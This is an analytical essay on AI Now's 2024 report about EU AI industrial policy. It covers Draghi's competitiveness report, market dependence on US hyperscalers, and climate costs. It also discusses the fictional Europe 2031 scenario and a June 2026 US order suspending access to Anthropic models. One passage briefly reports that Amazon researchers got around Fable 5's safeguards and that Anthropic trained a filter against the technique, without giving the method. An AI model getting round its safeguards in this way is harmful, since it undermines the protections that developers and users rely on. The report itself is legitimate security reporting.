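# AI Now's case for redirecting EU AI industrial policy toward the public interest

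## The report and the European policy it answered

The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* is a collection of eleven essays and one interview about how the European Union (EU) should use public money and regulation to shape artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared on 16 October 2024, a few weeks before a new European Commission, the EU's executive, took office. The editors argue that Europe has treated AI spending as a race against the United States and China without deciding what the spending is for, and they ask the EU to choose its public goals first. They also warn that much of the money may end up with the American companies that already dominate the field.

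The AI Now Institute is an American policy research organisation that studies the power of large technology companies. Its research areas include antitrust, algorithmic accountability, biometrics and climate. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the institute at the time, edited the report with two specialists in European policy: Frederike Kaltheuner, founding director of the European AI and Society Fund, and Leevi Saari, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam.

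The project had begun in March 2024 with a wider subject. In *AI Nationalism(s)*, Kak and Myers West (2024) collected essays on how governments were backing AI at home in the United States, India, the United Kingdom and other countries. In the essay on Europe, *To Innovate or to Regulate*, Max von Thun (2024) traced the revival of industrial policy largely to a fear of being left behind, and argued that the wish for European champions had led some policymakers to work against the EU's own AI Act. As the main example, the AI Now Institute's summary of the collection describes how France, Germany and Italy opposed strict duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build. The European startups Mistral and Aleph Alpha reportedly encouraged them. Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral in February 2024.

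The AI Now Institute's short statement *Public Interest AI for Europe* followed on 1 July 2024. It outlines much of the later report. AI Now argues that "there is no AI without Big Tech" because a few American and Chinese companies control computing power, data, talent and access to customers. It also asks whether Europe should invest in large-scale AI at all, and cites the Dutch child benefits scandal as a warning about automation in public services.

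### Industrial policy and the AI stack

Industrial policy is the deliberate use of public money, purchasing and rules to shape which industries grow and how. Subsidies and tax credits are the familiar tools. The AI Now Institute's *AI and Industrial Policy* also includes antitrust, intellectual property law and rules on algorithmic accountability, because they too shape how industries develop. On that definition, a merger decision in Brussels is as much a part of AI industrial policy as a grant to a startup, which is why a report about public investment covers enforcement and trade at length.

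The "AI stack" means the layers an AI service depends on: chips, data centres and cloud computing, data, models, applications, and the channels that reach customers. One company rarely controls all of them. Mistral, for instance, trains its own models but develops them in partnership with the American chip designer Nvidia, and sells access to them through Microsoft's cloud as well as its own platform. Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud computing at global scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out computing power, invest in startups that rent it, and operate the online catalogues where many developers find models.

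The report uses "large-scale AI" to mean models that need very large amounts of computing power and data to train and run. The AI Now Institute editors distinguish these from smaller machine learning models, which may need far fewer resources, and complain that calls for Europe to "adopt AI" conflate the two. Most of their objections concern large-scale AI, not uses such as a hospital training a small model on its own scans.

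### What the EU was planning in 2024

The first policy that the report answers dates from 24 January 2024, about six weeks after political agreement on the AI Act. The European Commission's press release *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024) presented measures for young and small companies. The Act set limits on AI, and the package was meant to show that the EU would also help to build it.

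The package's main instrument was the AI Factory. The EU and its member states already owned a network of supercomputers, which they ran through a joint body, EuroHPC, mainly for science. The Commission proposed to amend EuroHPC's founding regulation so that EuroHPC could buy or upgrade machines dedicated to AI, and to give startups privileged access to them. Each factory would also help with programming, testing and evaluating models. A second initiative, GenAI4EU, was meant to address demand by supporting new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector, in areas such as robotics, health, manufacturing and climate. The package also set up the AI Office, the body inside the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and a consortium to collect language data for European models.

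Sources give different figures for the money involved. The Commission expected its support for generative AI to produce around €4 billion of additional public and private investment by 2027. The report's editors describe a €3 billion package. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London who wrote the report's second chapter, counts €3.3 billion for the AI Factories and half a billion for GenAI4EU. By any of these figures, the programme was small compared with private spending. Rikap notes that Microsoft alone had announced $4.7 billion of investment in Italy over two years, though she considers the plan's other problems more serious than its modest budget.

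Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* counts 19 AI factories built or at least designated by late 2025, and the EU has since added plans for up to five far larger "gigafactories".

### Draghi's case for investment

The second target, newer and far bigger, was the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to examine Europe's economic position. His report came out on 9 September 2024, five weeks before the AI Now collection.

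Draghi starts with the EU's slow growth. Measured at constant prices, the EU economy was slightly more than 15% smaller than the American one in 2002 and 30% smaller in 2023. Adjusted for purchasing power, the gap is 12%, and Draghi cautions in a footnote against reading any single figure as exact. About 70% of the difference in output per person comes from lower productivity, and the technology sector accounts for most of the productivity gap. Draghi expects the ageing workforce to be shrinking by close to two million workers a year by 2040. If productivity grows no faster than it has since 2015, the EU economy will only just maintain its size until 2050.

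Draghi then argues that Europe needs growth to pay for its welfare state. Europe has promised to decarbonise, rearm, digitalise and keep its social protections, and a stagnant economy will not generate enough money to do all of this. Without higher productivity, he warns, "we will not be able to finance our social model". On this argument, people who care about equality and public services should want growth because it pays for them. Draghi does not want Europe to enter a zero-sum contest for export markets or lower wages to undercut rivals, a point that the Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, singled out as a break with the policies of the eurozone debt crisis.

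Draghi's headline figure is an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of public and private investment a year. That is around 5% of the EU's GDP, whereas Marshall Plan aid came to 1–2% a year in the countries that received it. The figure covers much more than AI. In *Address by Mr. Draghi*, Draghi (2024) told the European Parliament that it was the cost of meeting goals the EU had already adopted: carbon neutrality by 2050, more spending on innovation, NATO's defence target and better digital infrastructure. Private investors have historically supplied about four fifths of investment in Europe. Draghi thought they could not finance this increase without public support, and he proposed common EU debt for some shared projects, such as breakthrough research and electricity grids.

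Draghi judged that Europe had "lost" the cloud market and presented AI as its next chance. Kroet (2024), in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi*, reported from the document that the United States had produced around 70% of foundation models since 2017 and that three American hyperscalers held over 65% of the global cloud market. Draghi told Parliament that many industrial uses do not need the latest generative AI, and he did not propose that Europe match American companies model for model. He said Europe could lower the cost of adoption by enlarging its supercomputer network and opening it to more companies. He also wanted far more spending on skills, since in his view technological progress and social inclusion do not always go together.

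Draghi told Parliament that his proposals were not a programme for "national champions". But the AI Now Institute editors point out that the more detailed second part of his report refers to "EU-wide industrial champions" and contains a plan for leading European companies to cooperate on AI in sectors such as cars and telecoms, with protection from antitrust enforcement. The editors support his call for trade unions and civil society to take part in setting goals. They mainly dispute his assumption that AI investment will deliver the productivity on which everything else depends.

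The Commission quickly built on Draghi's analysis in its "competitiveness compass" of January 2025, a roadmap for the following five years. But a year after his report came out, Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that Europe still had no clear path to financing the investment it needed.

### The twelve chapters and the seven recommendations

After the editors' opening chapter, the collection has three parts. In "Why AI?", contributors question the reasons for investing. Rikap writes about the structure of the AI market, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra writes about mergers and partnerships. Fieke Jansen and Michelle Thorne challenge the claim that AI is good for the climate, while Sarah Chander and Seda Gürses examine spending on policing and borders. "Levers of Influence" covers tools that governments already have: subsidies for chip factories (Margarida Silva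 and Jeroen Merk), public procurement (Kim van Sparrentak and Simona de Heer), trade agreements (Burcu Kilic) and openness (Udbhav Tiwari). "Building Alternatives" contains Francesca Bria's proposal for a European "EuroStack", an interview in which Francesco Bonfiglio explains why the cloud project Gaia-X disappointed, and Zuzanna Warso's essay on public digital infrastructure.

The contributors have different backgrounds, and some have a stake in the outcome. Van Sparrentak is a Green member of the European Parliament who negotiated the AI Act for her group. Bonfiglio ran Gaia-X from 2020 to 2023 and, according to his AI Now Institute biography, has since 2024 headed Dynamo, a company that brings together European cloud providers. He would presumably gain if governments moved their business away from the hyperscalers, though that does not make his account of Gaia-X wrong.

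An unsigned executive summary sets out seven recommendations, which the editors' chapter then takes up one by one. In brief, the AI Now Institute asks the EU to:

1. Adopt a public-interest vision for AI, and first test the claim that investing in AI brings social and economic benefit.
2. Design industrial policy so that it does not strengthen the companies that already dominate the AI stack.
3. Recognise that large-scale AI, on its current course, may be irreconcilable with Europe's climate goals.
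4. Attach conditions on accountability, climate and labour to public funding, land, water and energy.
5. Stop encouraging the uncritical use of AI in sensitive social domains.
6. Combine investment with bold enforcement of regulation.
7. Take account of what EU trade and industrial policy does to the rest of the world.

These seven vary widely in how much they would require. The second sets only a minimum, that public money should not make concentration worse. The third is a judgement about facts, and its certainty varies. Large-scale AI is "inconsistent" with climate goals in the heading, but in the text below it the two only "might" conflict irreconcilably. None of the seven specifies a sum, a deadline or a responsible institution. Proposals that detailed appear only in the individual chapters, whose authors disagree with one another.

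Rikap wants the EU to plan AI democratically, with a public cloud, foundation models that Europe would govern as a commons, and a new supervisory institution independent of companies and national governments. The institution would check energy and water use, but her plan still involves building large models, which fits poorly with the third recommendation. Bria would build European infrastructure from the chips upward. Chander and Gürses warn that expanding computing infrastructure can itself put the economic interests of technology companies at the centre of public institutions. Caffarra asks competition authorities to change how they judge deals between hyperscalers and AI startups.

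The editors acknowledge that their authors "differ in their stances, backgrounds, and political positioning" and say they agree only that past tools and approaches have failed. The phrase "the report argues" is therefore often imprecise. A contributor who wrote about procurement has not necessarily endorsed Rikap's proposals on planning or Bria's on infrastructure, and the seven recommendations are best read as the editors' synthesis.

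### Reception and later work

Most notices of the report came from contributors' own organisations. Warso (2024), in *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*, announced it on the day of publication for Open Future, the think tank where she is research director, and summarised her own chapter. The Green Web Foundation, where Thorne is director of strategy, recommended the report to EU policymakers in *What should Europe’s nascent industrial policy for AI mean?* Thorne posted much the same text on her personal site under the title *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of “Sustainable AI”*. Outside these organisations, the executive summary also went out on the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian centre for research on the internet and society. These announcements came from people who agreed with the report or had helped to write it. None of them disputes or tests its claims, and they are poor evidence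 of its influence on officials in Brussels.

The editors started a newsletter, *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, on 14 November 2024. In it, Saari and Kaltheuner covered the new Commission's first hundred days, the Chinese model developer DeepSeek, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. In the June 2025 issue, they wrote about efforts to "simplify" the AI Act and Mistral's entry into the cloud business.

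In June 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari began a three-part series on the website Tech Policy Press, in partnership with AI Now. The Commission had just presented a "technological sovereignty" package with new legislation on chips, cloud and AI. In *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) observed that sovereignty had become an additional goal of a programme once framed as competitiveness. The 2024 report began with strategy documents and the assumptions behind them, whereas in the series they start with particular companies and examine who supplies them and where their revenue goes. In July 2024 AI Now had also asked whether Europe should invest in large-scale AI at all, but Kaltheuner and Saari now call how much to build a political question that they do not presume to answer.

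## Whether competitiveness is the right goal for European AI policy

The AI Now Institute editors object to the purpose of European AI spending before they object to any single programme. Their argument has four steps:

1. "Competitiveness" and "sovereignty" have no settled meaning, so officials cannot use them to decide what to fund.
2. EU policymakers assume that large-scale AI will bring economic and social benefits, but the evidence for this is weak.
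3. Large-scale AI has costs that conflict with other EU commitments, especially on climate and fundamental rights.
4. The EU should therefore state a public goal first, and then ask whether spending on AI serves it.

AI Now's conclusion does not depend on all of its premises. Even a government certain that AI would raise productivity would have to decide how much electricity to allocate to it, and could not decide that on productivity alone. But if the gains are enormous and go only to countries that move quickly, a long debate about goals could leave Europe without the means to pursue any of them. *Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional scenario about the continent's decline, makes this argument.

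### What competitiveness and sovereignty mean

In 1993 Jacques Delors, then President of the European Commission, blamed Europe's economic troubles on too little investment in high technology. The economist Paul Krugman replied a year later that competitiveness was a meaningless term for a national economy and "a dangerous obsession". Unlike companies, which compete for the same customers and can go out of business if they lose, countries do not close and are each other's customers. The AI Now Institute editors apply this argument to the AI race, where they think it is rarely obvious who is competing or what the competition is.

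Krugman's objection is stronger against slogans than against Draghi's case, which rests on productivity rather than on beating rivals. Most of Draghi's argument would survive without the word "competitiveness". Productivity can be measured, but measuring it does not settle which technology a government should fund or who should receive the gains. Burcu Kilic, in her chapter on trade, warns that growth in output per person can come at the expense of workers and the environment.

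"Sovereignty" is harder to define. The editors find people using it interchangeably for state sovereignty, control over data and strategic autonomy, which can require different purchases. A European-owned data centre might keep files out of reach of American law while still depending on American chips. Francesco Bonfiglio recalls this confusion at Gaia-X, where some members wanted a European hyperscaler and others wanted restrictions on American companies or a body that would set compulsory standards. He says the Commission never clearly defined digital sovereignty.

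"Competitiveness" and "sovereignty" can be defined, though. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) moderated a debate between Kaltheuner and Maximilian Negele, an AI governance researcher at Oxford and one of the scenario's eight authors. Negele used "competitiveness" to mean the economic value a country creates on its own soil, and "sovereignty" to mean whether somebody else can "pull the rug from under you". By these definitions, a country could be competitive and still have little sovereignty. Kaltheuner found the distinction smart but too narrow, because a country is also dependent when foreign companies set its prices and collect most of the profit. The editors fairly criticize how officials use these words, but their criticism does not show that the words are useless.

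### Capability, economic gains and the need to build

The claim that AI's benefits are unproven combines three questions: whether AI is capable, whether Europe gains from it, and whether Europe must build it.

The AI Now Institute editors rely mainly on the economist Daron Acemoglu. They cite his May 2024 article for the view that careful analysis finds productivity gains that are significant but smaller than the technology industry promises. They also cite a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on automation and wage inequality in the United States. Both are older than the models now on sale, and the 2022 paper came out before ChatGPT.

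A case against European AI spending can no longer rest on the claim that large models do not work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 security issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

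Whether Europe gains is less certain. A model can be excellent at a task but add little to a country's output if companies adopt it slowly or its supplier keeps most of the value. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner argues that Europe keeps only what is left after the owners of the models and data centres have taken their share. She also notes that AI laboratories have together lost tens of billions building frontier models (the most capable at any given time), and considers today's prices heavily subsidised. Prices have nevertheless kept falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest model at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text the model processes), down from $10 for its predecessor. Lower prices help European users, but they do not show how much more those users produce.

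Negele and Kaltheuner argued about forecasts, not measured productivity. Negele expects AI to have an effect like that of the industrial revolution, while Kaltheuner thinks it is closer to a "normal technology" that spreads slowly and unevenly. The editors' doubt about economy-wide gains therefore still stands, but they have not shown that the gains will be small.

The case for building large models in Europe is weaker than the case for using them. Calcara and Bosticco (2025) observe that the market is shifting from infrastructure towards end-user applications. They think a complete European AI stack is desirable in principle, but warn that in pursuing one the EU may underestimate how limited its resources are and how hard it is to choose priorities. Lemke (2026), in *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, examined startups in five strategic markets and found that their specialisms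 reflect Europe's industrial strengths, though with gaps. The AI Now editors add that infrastructure for training large models is hard to repurpose if the plan fails.

### Climate and the demand for electricity

In their chapter for the AI Now Institute, Fieke Jansen and Michelle Thorne reject the idea that AI is good for the climate. European policymakers often argue that it is, either because it can make other industries more efficient or because it will create the wealth to pay for decarbonisation. Jansen and Thorne accuse AI's promoters of "predatory delay", the writer Alex Steffen's phrase, which they use to mean treating optimism about a future technology as a reason to postpone measures that already work.

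Jansen and Thorne give farming as one example. AI may help farmers spread pesticides more efficiently, but it also ties them to large technology companies and delays deeper reform of agriculture. They also point out that oil companies buy AI to find and extract more fossil fuel. In their notes, they cite a forecast that the oil and gas industry's spending on AI software will rise from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $2.9 billion in 2027. They describe data centre operators reserving far more grid capacity than they use, which can keep others from connecting to renewable power.

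These examples show that polluting industries can use AI as readily as clean ones. But the charge of delay needs evidence that a European government put off a climate measure because it was waiting for AI, which the examples don't provide. The argument about resources is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The collection gives two figures for data centres' share of electricity. Jansen and Thorne put it at 4% of total EU demand in 2022, citing the International Energy Agency, which forecast that consumption would rise by about a third by 2026, to almost 150 terawatt-hours (TWh). Francesca Bria writes that data centres "already consume" 2.7% of Europe's electricity. She gives no year, but her source is a Commission release from November 2020, so her figure is at least two years older. Both figures include data centres that run ordinary websites and office software, so neither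 measures AI's share alone.

The report put data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use at a fifth. In *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026), Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland gives the latest figure as 23%. She connects the growth with high household bills and with a government plan for a terminal to import fracked gas from the United States, although Ireland bans fracking.

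Leonard helped to organise a weekend of protests across Europe in early November 2026, during the Commission's European AI Innovation Month. More than 100 groups in 15 countries backed the campaign, Stop Dirty Data Centres, and had planned 85 actions by the day before the protests began. They want a moratorium on large new data centres while the public debates the effects on energy, water and local communities. On 4 June that year, protesters marched in London against a proposed data centre at Brick Lane. Aurora Gómez, from a Spanish group whose name means "your cloud dries my river", said the group had spent four years travelling to small towns to build support.

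### Welfare, policing and borders

When officials promise that AI will improve public services, the AI Now Institute editors are concerned about whether they mean better decisions or only cheaper ones. The editors cite Philip Alston, who warned in 2019, as the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, that automated welfare systems were harming the poorest people. They also cite Amnesty International's work on Serbia's welfare state and Human Rights Watch's on algorithms that allocate cash assistance. In such cases, the editors write, automation can exclude people from essential support and leave already marginalised people to prove the system wrong.

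Alston's warning predates the generative models that the EU now promotes, and a welfare office can deny someone benefits unfairly without a large model. These cases are therefore limited evidence about large-scale AI. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem, either. If a government automates a service mainly to cut costs, a more accurate system could still leave claimants with no one to appeal to.

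Sarah Chander and Seda Gürses focus more on the state's aims. They describe EU policy as "securitisation", in which officials present an issue as an existential threat and use the urgency to escape ordinary limits. Their main example is migration. The EU border agency Frontex planned in 2023 to spend €260 million on IT systems and a further €180 million on border surveillance equipment. The AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from public transparency duties that apply to other high-risk uses. Chander and Gürses argue that this spending moves money from social provision to surveillance, and that officials now use the language of competitiveness to present Europe's economic position as a security threat too.

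Frontex's budget is separate from the subsidies for AI startups and supercomputers, so cancelling those subsidies would not stop the purchases at the border. Still, officials would need a view of what AI is for to choose a hospital system over a deportation system, because a general aim of adopting more AI gives them no reason to prefer either one.

### The warning in *Europe 2031*

AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote the scenario *Europe 2031* in a personal capacity. They describe it as disciplined imagination rather than prediction. The early chapters retell real events from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the rest is fiction.

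In 2027 a powerful open-source model sets off a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that have switched to European AI providers suffer most, because their defences lag behind the frontier. The United States and China then ban open-source frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones. By 2029 computing power is so scarce that Washington rations advanced AI by country, and American cloud companies halve their allocations to most of Europe. European growth falls far behind. American AI companies buy up struggling carmakers and turn their plants into robot factories, while rising welfare costs and a shrinking tax base push France into a debt spiral. In 2031 Washington moves to seize ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that produce advanced chips, and Europe has no leverage left.

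The story is based on the expectation that AI will match or exceed the industrial revolution, within years instead of decades. Europe controls about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80%, so Washington can limit what Europeans use. The story argues that efforts to become self-sufficient are far too small and produce inferior substitutes. It favors making Europe indispensable to others, so that cutting it off would harm them.

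They recommend five things:

- tens of gigawatts of computing capacity on European soil, which Europe would build partly with American providers in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI;
- a coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom;
- labour reform on the Danish model, with flexible employment rules alongside retraining and income support;
- investment in robotics and industrial AI, where they think Europe can still lead;
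- a positive account of what AI could do for society.

The scenario seriously challenges AI Now's order of priorities. If it is right, a Europe without frontier AI could not fund the public services or defend the rights that a public-interest policy is meant to protect. Careful consultation would be part of the problem, since Europe's consensus-seeking institutions react too slowly in the scenario.

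### The American restriction of June 2026

Events soon strengthened the warning. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

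The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. It tested other models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new filter to block the technique.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other partners at home and abroad. It also promised US officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national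 security, for testing before release.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks and was not aimed at Europe. Its stated cause was a security flaw, whereas rationing in the scenario results from a shortage of computing power. But it showed that Washington could cut European customers off from a leading commercial model overnight, and US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. In the debate that Jahangir moderated, Negele said the episode had "somewhat vindicated" the scenario, which had placed such a loss of access in 2029.

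The Fable 5 order is weaker support for the scenario's remedy. More data centres in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Negele answers that Europe could threaten to shut down computing capacity that American companies needed. That might deter a future order, but only if Washington valued the capacity more than whatever it hoped to gain from the order.

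### Kaltheuner's reply

Kaltheuner shares the scenario's urgency and much of its frustration with Brussels. She objects that it considers the consequences of ignoring a danger that turns out to be real, but not those of preparing for one that does not. She starts with the proposal's target of having 15% of the world's AI computing power in Europe by 2031. Using the proposal's own growth assumptions, she calculates that this means 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 TWh a year, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024 and over three times the 2026 forecast in Jansen and Thorne's chapter for all EU data centres.

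She also questions what this capacity would be used for. Robotics and industrial AI need far less of it, so most of the capacity would run American models on infrastructure American companies own. American providers would also want concessions, such as tax breaks, guaranteed power and looser environmental rules. She doesn't trust security guarantees from Washington either. In the scenario, the United States rations access by a routine executive decision, and it is hard to see how a promise would have prevented that. She compares the plan with Europe's belief that buying Russian oil and gas made conflict too expensive for Russia.

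Her other objection is that the plan works only if the best models stay well ahead of the rest and their advantage is worth what users pay for it. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the gap has shrunk from between one and two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. She also argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be good enough for many purposes. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique offer some support, since weaker models could do the same work, but the company says the technique did not unlock Mythos 5's more advanced abilities. In cybersecurity, where attackers benefit from the best available model, a three-month gap could matter a great deal.

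Her series with Saari broadens the argument beyond access. The first part is about European startups that build on American models, and the second is about why the German translation company DeepL, which trains its own models, chose Amazon's cloud to serve customers worldwide. The final part, on what Europe should do, was unfinished at the time of the debate. Kaltheuner said it would recommend policies that make sense under several possible futures, above all rules that let customers switch between models and cloud providers. Negele agreed that governments should plan for more than one scenario, and was open to a more active role in shaping the market.

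Negele said his group was not recommending public money for computing capacity, but the first recommendation in *Europe 2031* is to mobilise "public and private capital" on a scale without peacetime precedent. Kaltheuner writes that its recommendations weaken labour protections and ignore redistribution. They do call for more flexible labour markets, but they also call for income support and a fair distribution of the gains.

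Her reply is a successful argument against the proposed building programme, but it does less to address the underlying worry. Europe could reject the 55 gigawatts and still lose access to a model that its hospitals or banks had come to rely on.

### Whether "public interest" is any clearer

The AI Now editors don't define "public interest" but ask which public and whose interest European policy should serve, and their contributors give different answers. Bria treats digital infrastructure as a public good and endorses Draghi's €800 billion as the investment Europe needs. Cecilia Rikap wants economic gains and efficiency to "take a back seat" to people, the planet and democracy. Jansen and Thorne put environmental justice first, and Zuzanna Warso asks whether infrastructure is public in its access, functions and ownership. Bria and Chander could therefore both support a public-interest AI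 policy but disagree about whether to build the data centres.

Supporters of competitiveness can claim the same values. *Europe's Path to Competitiveness in the Global AI Race*, published by the think tank cep a month after the AI Now report, presents a competitive AI industry as something Europe needs alongside its democratic and liberal values. If "competitiveness" is too vague to be a goal, so is "public interest", at least until someone turns it into aims that a programme could fail to meet, such as shorter hospital waiting times or a limit on data centres' electricity use.

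The editors argue that the public should help set the aims. The AI Now Institute report calls for trade unions, civil society and affected communities to help write the conditions for public support. There is a good case for this, because people who live beside a data centre know about problems it causes that a ministry may miss, and a policy they helped shape is likely to last longer. Kaltheuner also fears that a huge investment made against public opinion would damage trust in democratic institutions if it failed.

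Public participation cannot establish whether AI raises productivity, and it does not remove conflicts between groups. A town may reject a data centre that a national health service needs. AI Now's report does not say who would decide in such a case, or whether participating groups could block a project or only comment on it.

Taking part in lawmaking may also come too late to matter. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*, Warso argues that companies and officials increasingly exercise power through investment decisions and industrial partnerships, which the public can scrutinise even less than legislation. She considers making those decisions visible the first step towards accountability. That is still far off for data centres. Residents have little basis for deciding whether to accept a site if they cannot see its energy and water figures. According to Jahangir, the newsroom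 Lighthouse Reports has brought a legal challenge over EU secrecy about data centres' environmental impact, relying on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

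## Whether public spending would deepen dependence on US technology firms

The AI Now Institute's second recommendation is that industrial policy should not strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Whether EU spending meets that test depends on where the money ends up. If the EU gives a startup €1 million to build a product on a large model, the startup will probably rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from a smaller provider whose data centre runs on Nvidia chips. Unless it trains its own model, it also pays for someone else's. Many of its customers buy software through the three big clouds, so it has to sell there too. Some of the €1 million therefore becomes revenue for American companies, and the startup pays them more as its business grows.

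Free time on an EU supercomputer would remove only some of these payments. A company can train a model on a public machine, but it then has to run the model every time a customer uses it. Cecilia Rikap argues that startups will still be "pushed to sell where demand goes", which means the hyperscalers' clouds. Neither she nor the editors estimate how much of a typical grant leaves Europe this way. The share could be small for a startup that spends most of its money on salaries.

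### Core and periphery

Rikap describes AI as a stable core of large technology companies, chiefly the three hyperscalers, surrounded by a "turbulent periphery" of startups and partners. She doubts that this is a market in the usual sense, because the three hyperscalers plan much of what the others make without owning them. They invest in startups, fund academic research and set the terms on which developers use their clouds. In 2023 they supplied two thirds of the $27 billion invested in generative AI startups.

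On this account, more competition among startups helps the core, because rivals improve their models and cut their prices, and all of them need computing power. Europe could therefore create hundreds of AI startups and still enrich the hyperscalers. Large European companies belong to the periphery too. Google lists eighty strategic partners in Europe, including Renault and LVMH, and Rikap doubts that they would break their agreements for an EU research grant. European capital doesn't necessarily stay in Europe either. In February 2024, 59% of the companies that had received venture capital from the German software company SAP were based in the United States, and 11% were German.

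In the Green European Journal interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap explains why she leaves Nvidia out of this top group. Nvidia has a "chokepoint", control of one market that others cannot avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have several, along with a "panopticon", a view across many industries that lets them plan what other companies do. She compares the cloud to a supermarket where companies rent software, models and data as well as machines, without getting the underlying code. Nvidia is now trying to build its own cloud, which she takes as a sign of the cloud's importance.

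Rikap's theory is hard to test because it can attribute European startups' failure to the strength of the core and count their success as growth of the periphery. Anthropic took billions from Amazon and then built models that lead the field in finding software vulnerabilities, so a startup can take a hyperscaler's money and still succeed at its own layer. Rikap could reply that Amazon profits either way. Better evidence against her theory would be a company that grew large without getting its computing or its customers from hyperscalers.

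Sarah Chander and Seda Gürses think the payments are the smaller part of the problem. They describe the cloud and the devices connected to it as a production environment, closer to a factory than to a product. They argue that a carmaker that runs its assembly line through the cloud starts to organise itself like a digital services company, and that its provider can then shape operations in the provider's own interests. If this is right, subsidies that encourage hospitals and manufacturers to adopt AI could create more lasting dependence than grants to startups. Their evidence is thin, though. For the carmaker, they cite an IT company's success story about moving a production floor to the cloud, which is evidence that such moves happen but not that the provider then steered the business.

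### The sample of European companies

The AI Now Institute editors studied what they call a sample of prominent European companies to see how they fit into this market. The appendix lists eleven companies (six French, four German and one Finnish) but doesn't say how they were chosen. Together they had raised about $3.3 billion in venture capital before September 2024, and 57% of that went to two of them, Mistral and the military AI company Helsing. A sample this small, picked for prominence, can illustrate the argument but can't establish what is typical of Europe.

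Investors rarely publish how much each contributed, so the editors divided each funding round's total, taken from the data company FactSet, equally among the participants. They acknowledge that this understates the share of the lead investor, who typically contributes 20–50% of a round. For computing, they traced each startup's providers through public sources and looked up those providers' chips. They could not tell how much work each provider did and may have missed some providers.

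The editors found that funding for European startups was more varied than in the United States, where the technology giants supply much of the money. It came from local billionaires, national development banks, American venture capital funds and established companies in the startups' own industries. The drug company Sanofi had invested in Owkin, which uses AI for drug discovery, and the arms manufacturer Saab had invested in Helsing. The startups' sources of computing power were also fairly diverse. Some combined public supercomputers with several commercial clouds, or used "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. But most of these providers used Nvidia hardware.

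The editors write that this "flicker of diversity" disappears as companies grow, because only the hyperscalers can offer enough customers and enough capacity to serve them. This finding matters most for public policy but is also the least secure. The sample is a snapshot from 2024, so it can't be used to track companies as they grow. The editors rely instead on examples, above all Mistral's partnership with Microsoft and the Finnish company Silo AI's decision to offer its Viking models on Google's cloud.

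Silo AI is an odd example of growth, since it had raised only $10 million in venture capital. In 2024, the American chip designer AMD bought it for $665 million to help AMD's hardware compete with Nvidia's. As open models improved and training costs rose, Germany's Aleph Alpha announced in September 2024 that it would move away from building its own models and help other organisations use AI. It sells its software to companies and governments as "sovereign", which may protect it from American competitors for a while, although Microsoft also advertises sovereignty to European governments.

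Mistral's later history only partly fits the prediction. According to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), it now runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, at its Paris campus, but has not kept pace with OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data centre should reduce how much computing Mistral rents from hyperscalers, but the company still has ties to Nvidia. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) lists Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs among the European companies in which Nvidia has invested. Nvidia also helps European developers adapt their models to its chips and software.

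### Deals that merger law does not stop

Cristina Caffarra's chapter for the AI Now Institute explains how a cloud company could grow without buying a startup outright. It can invest without taking control, or hire the startup's staff and leave the company behind. To challenge such a deal, regulators have to establish that it is a merger and then present a "theory of harm", an account of how it would damage competition.

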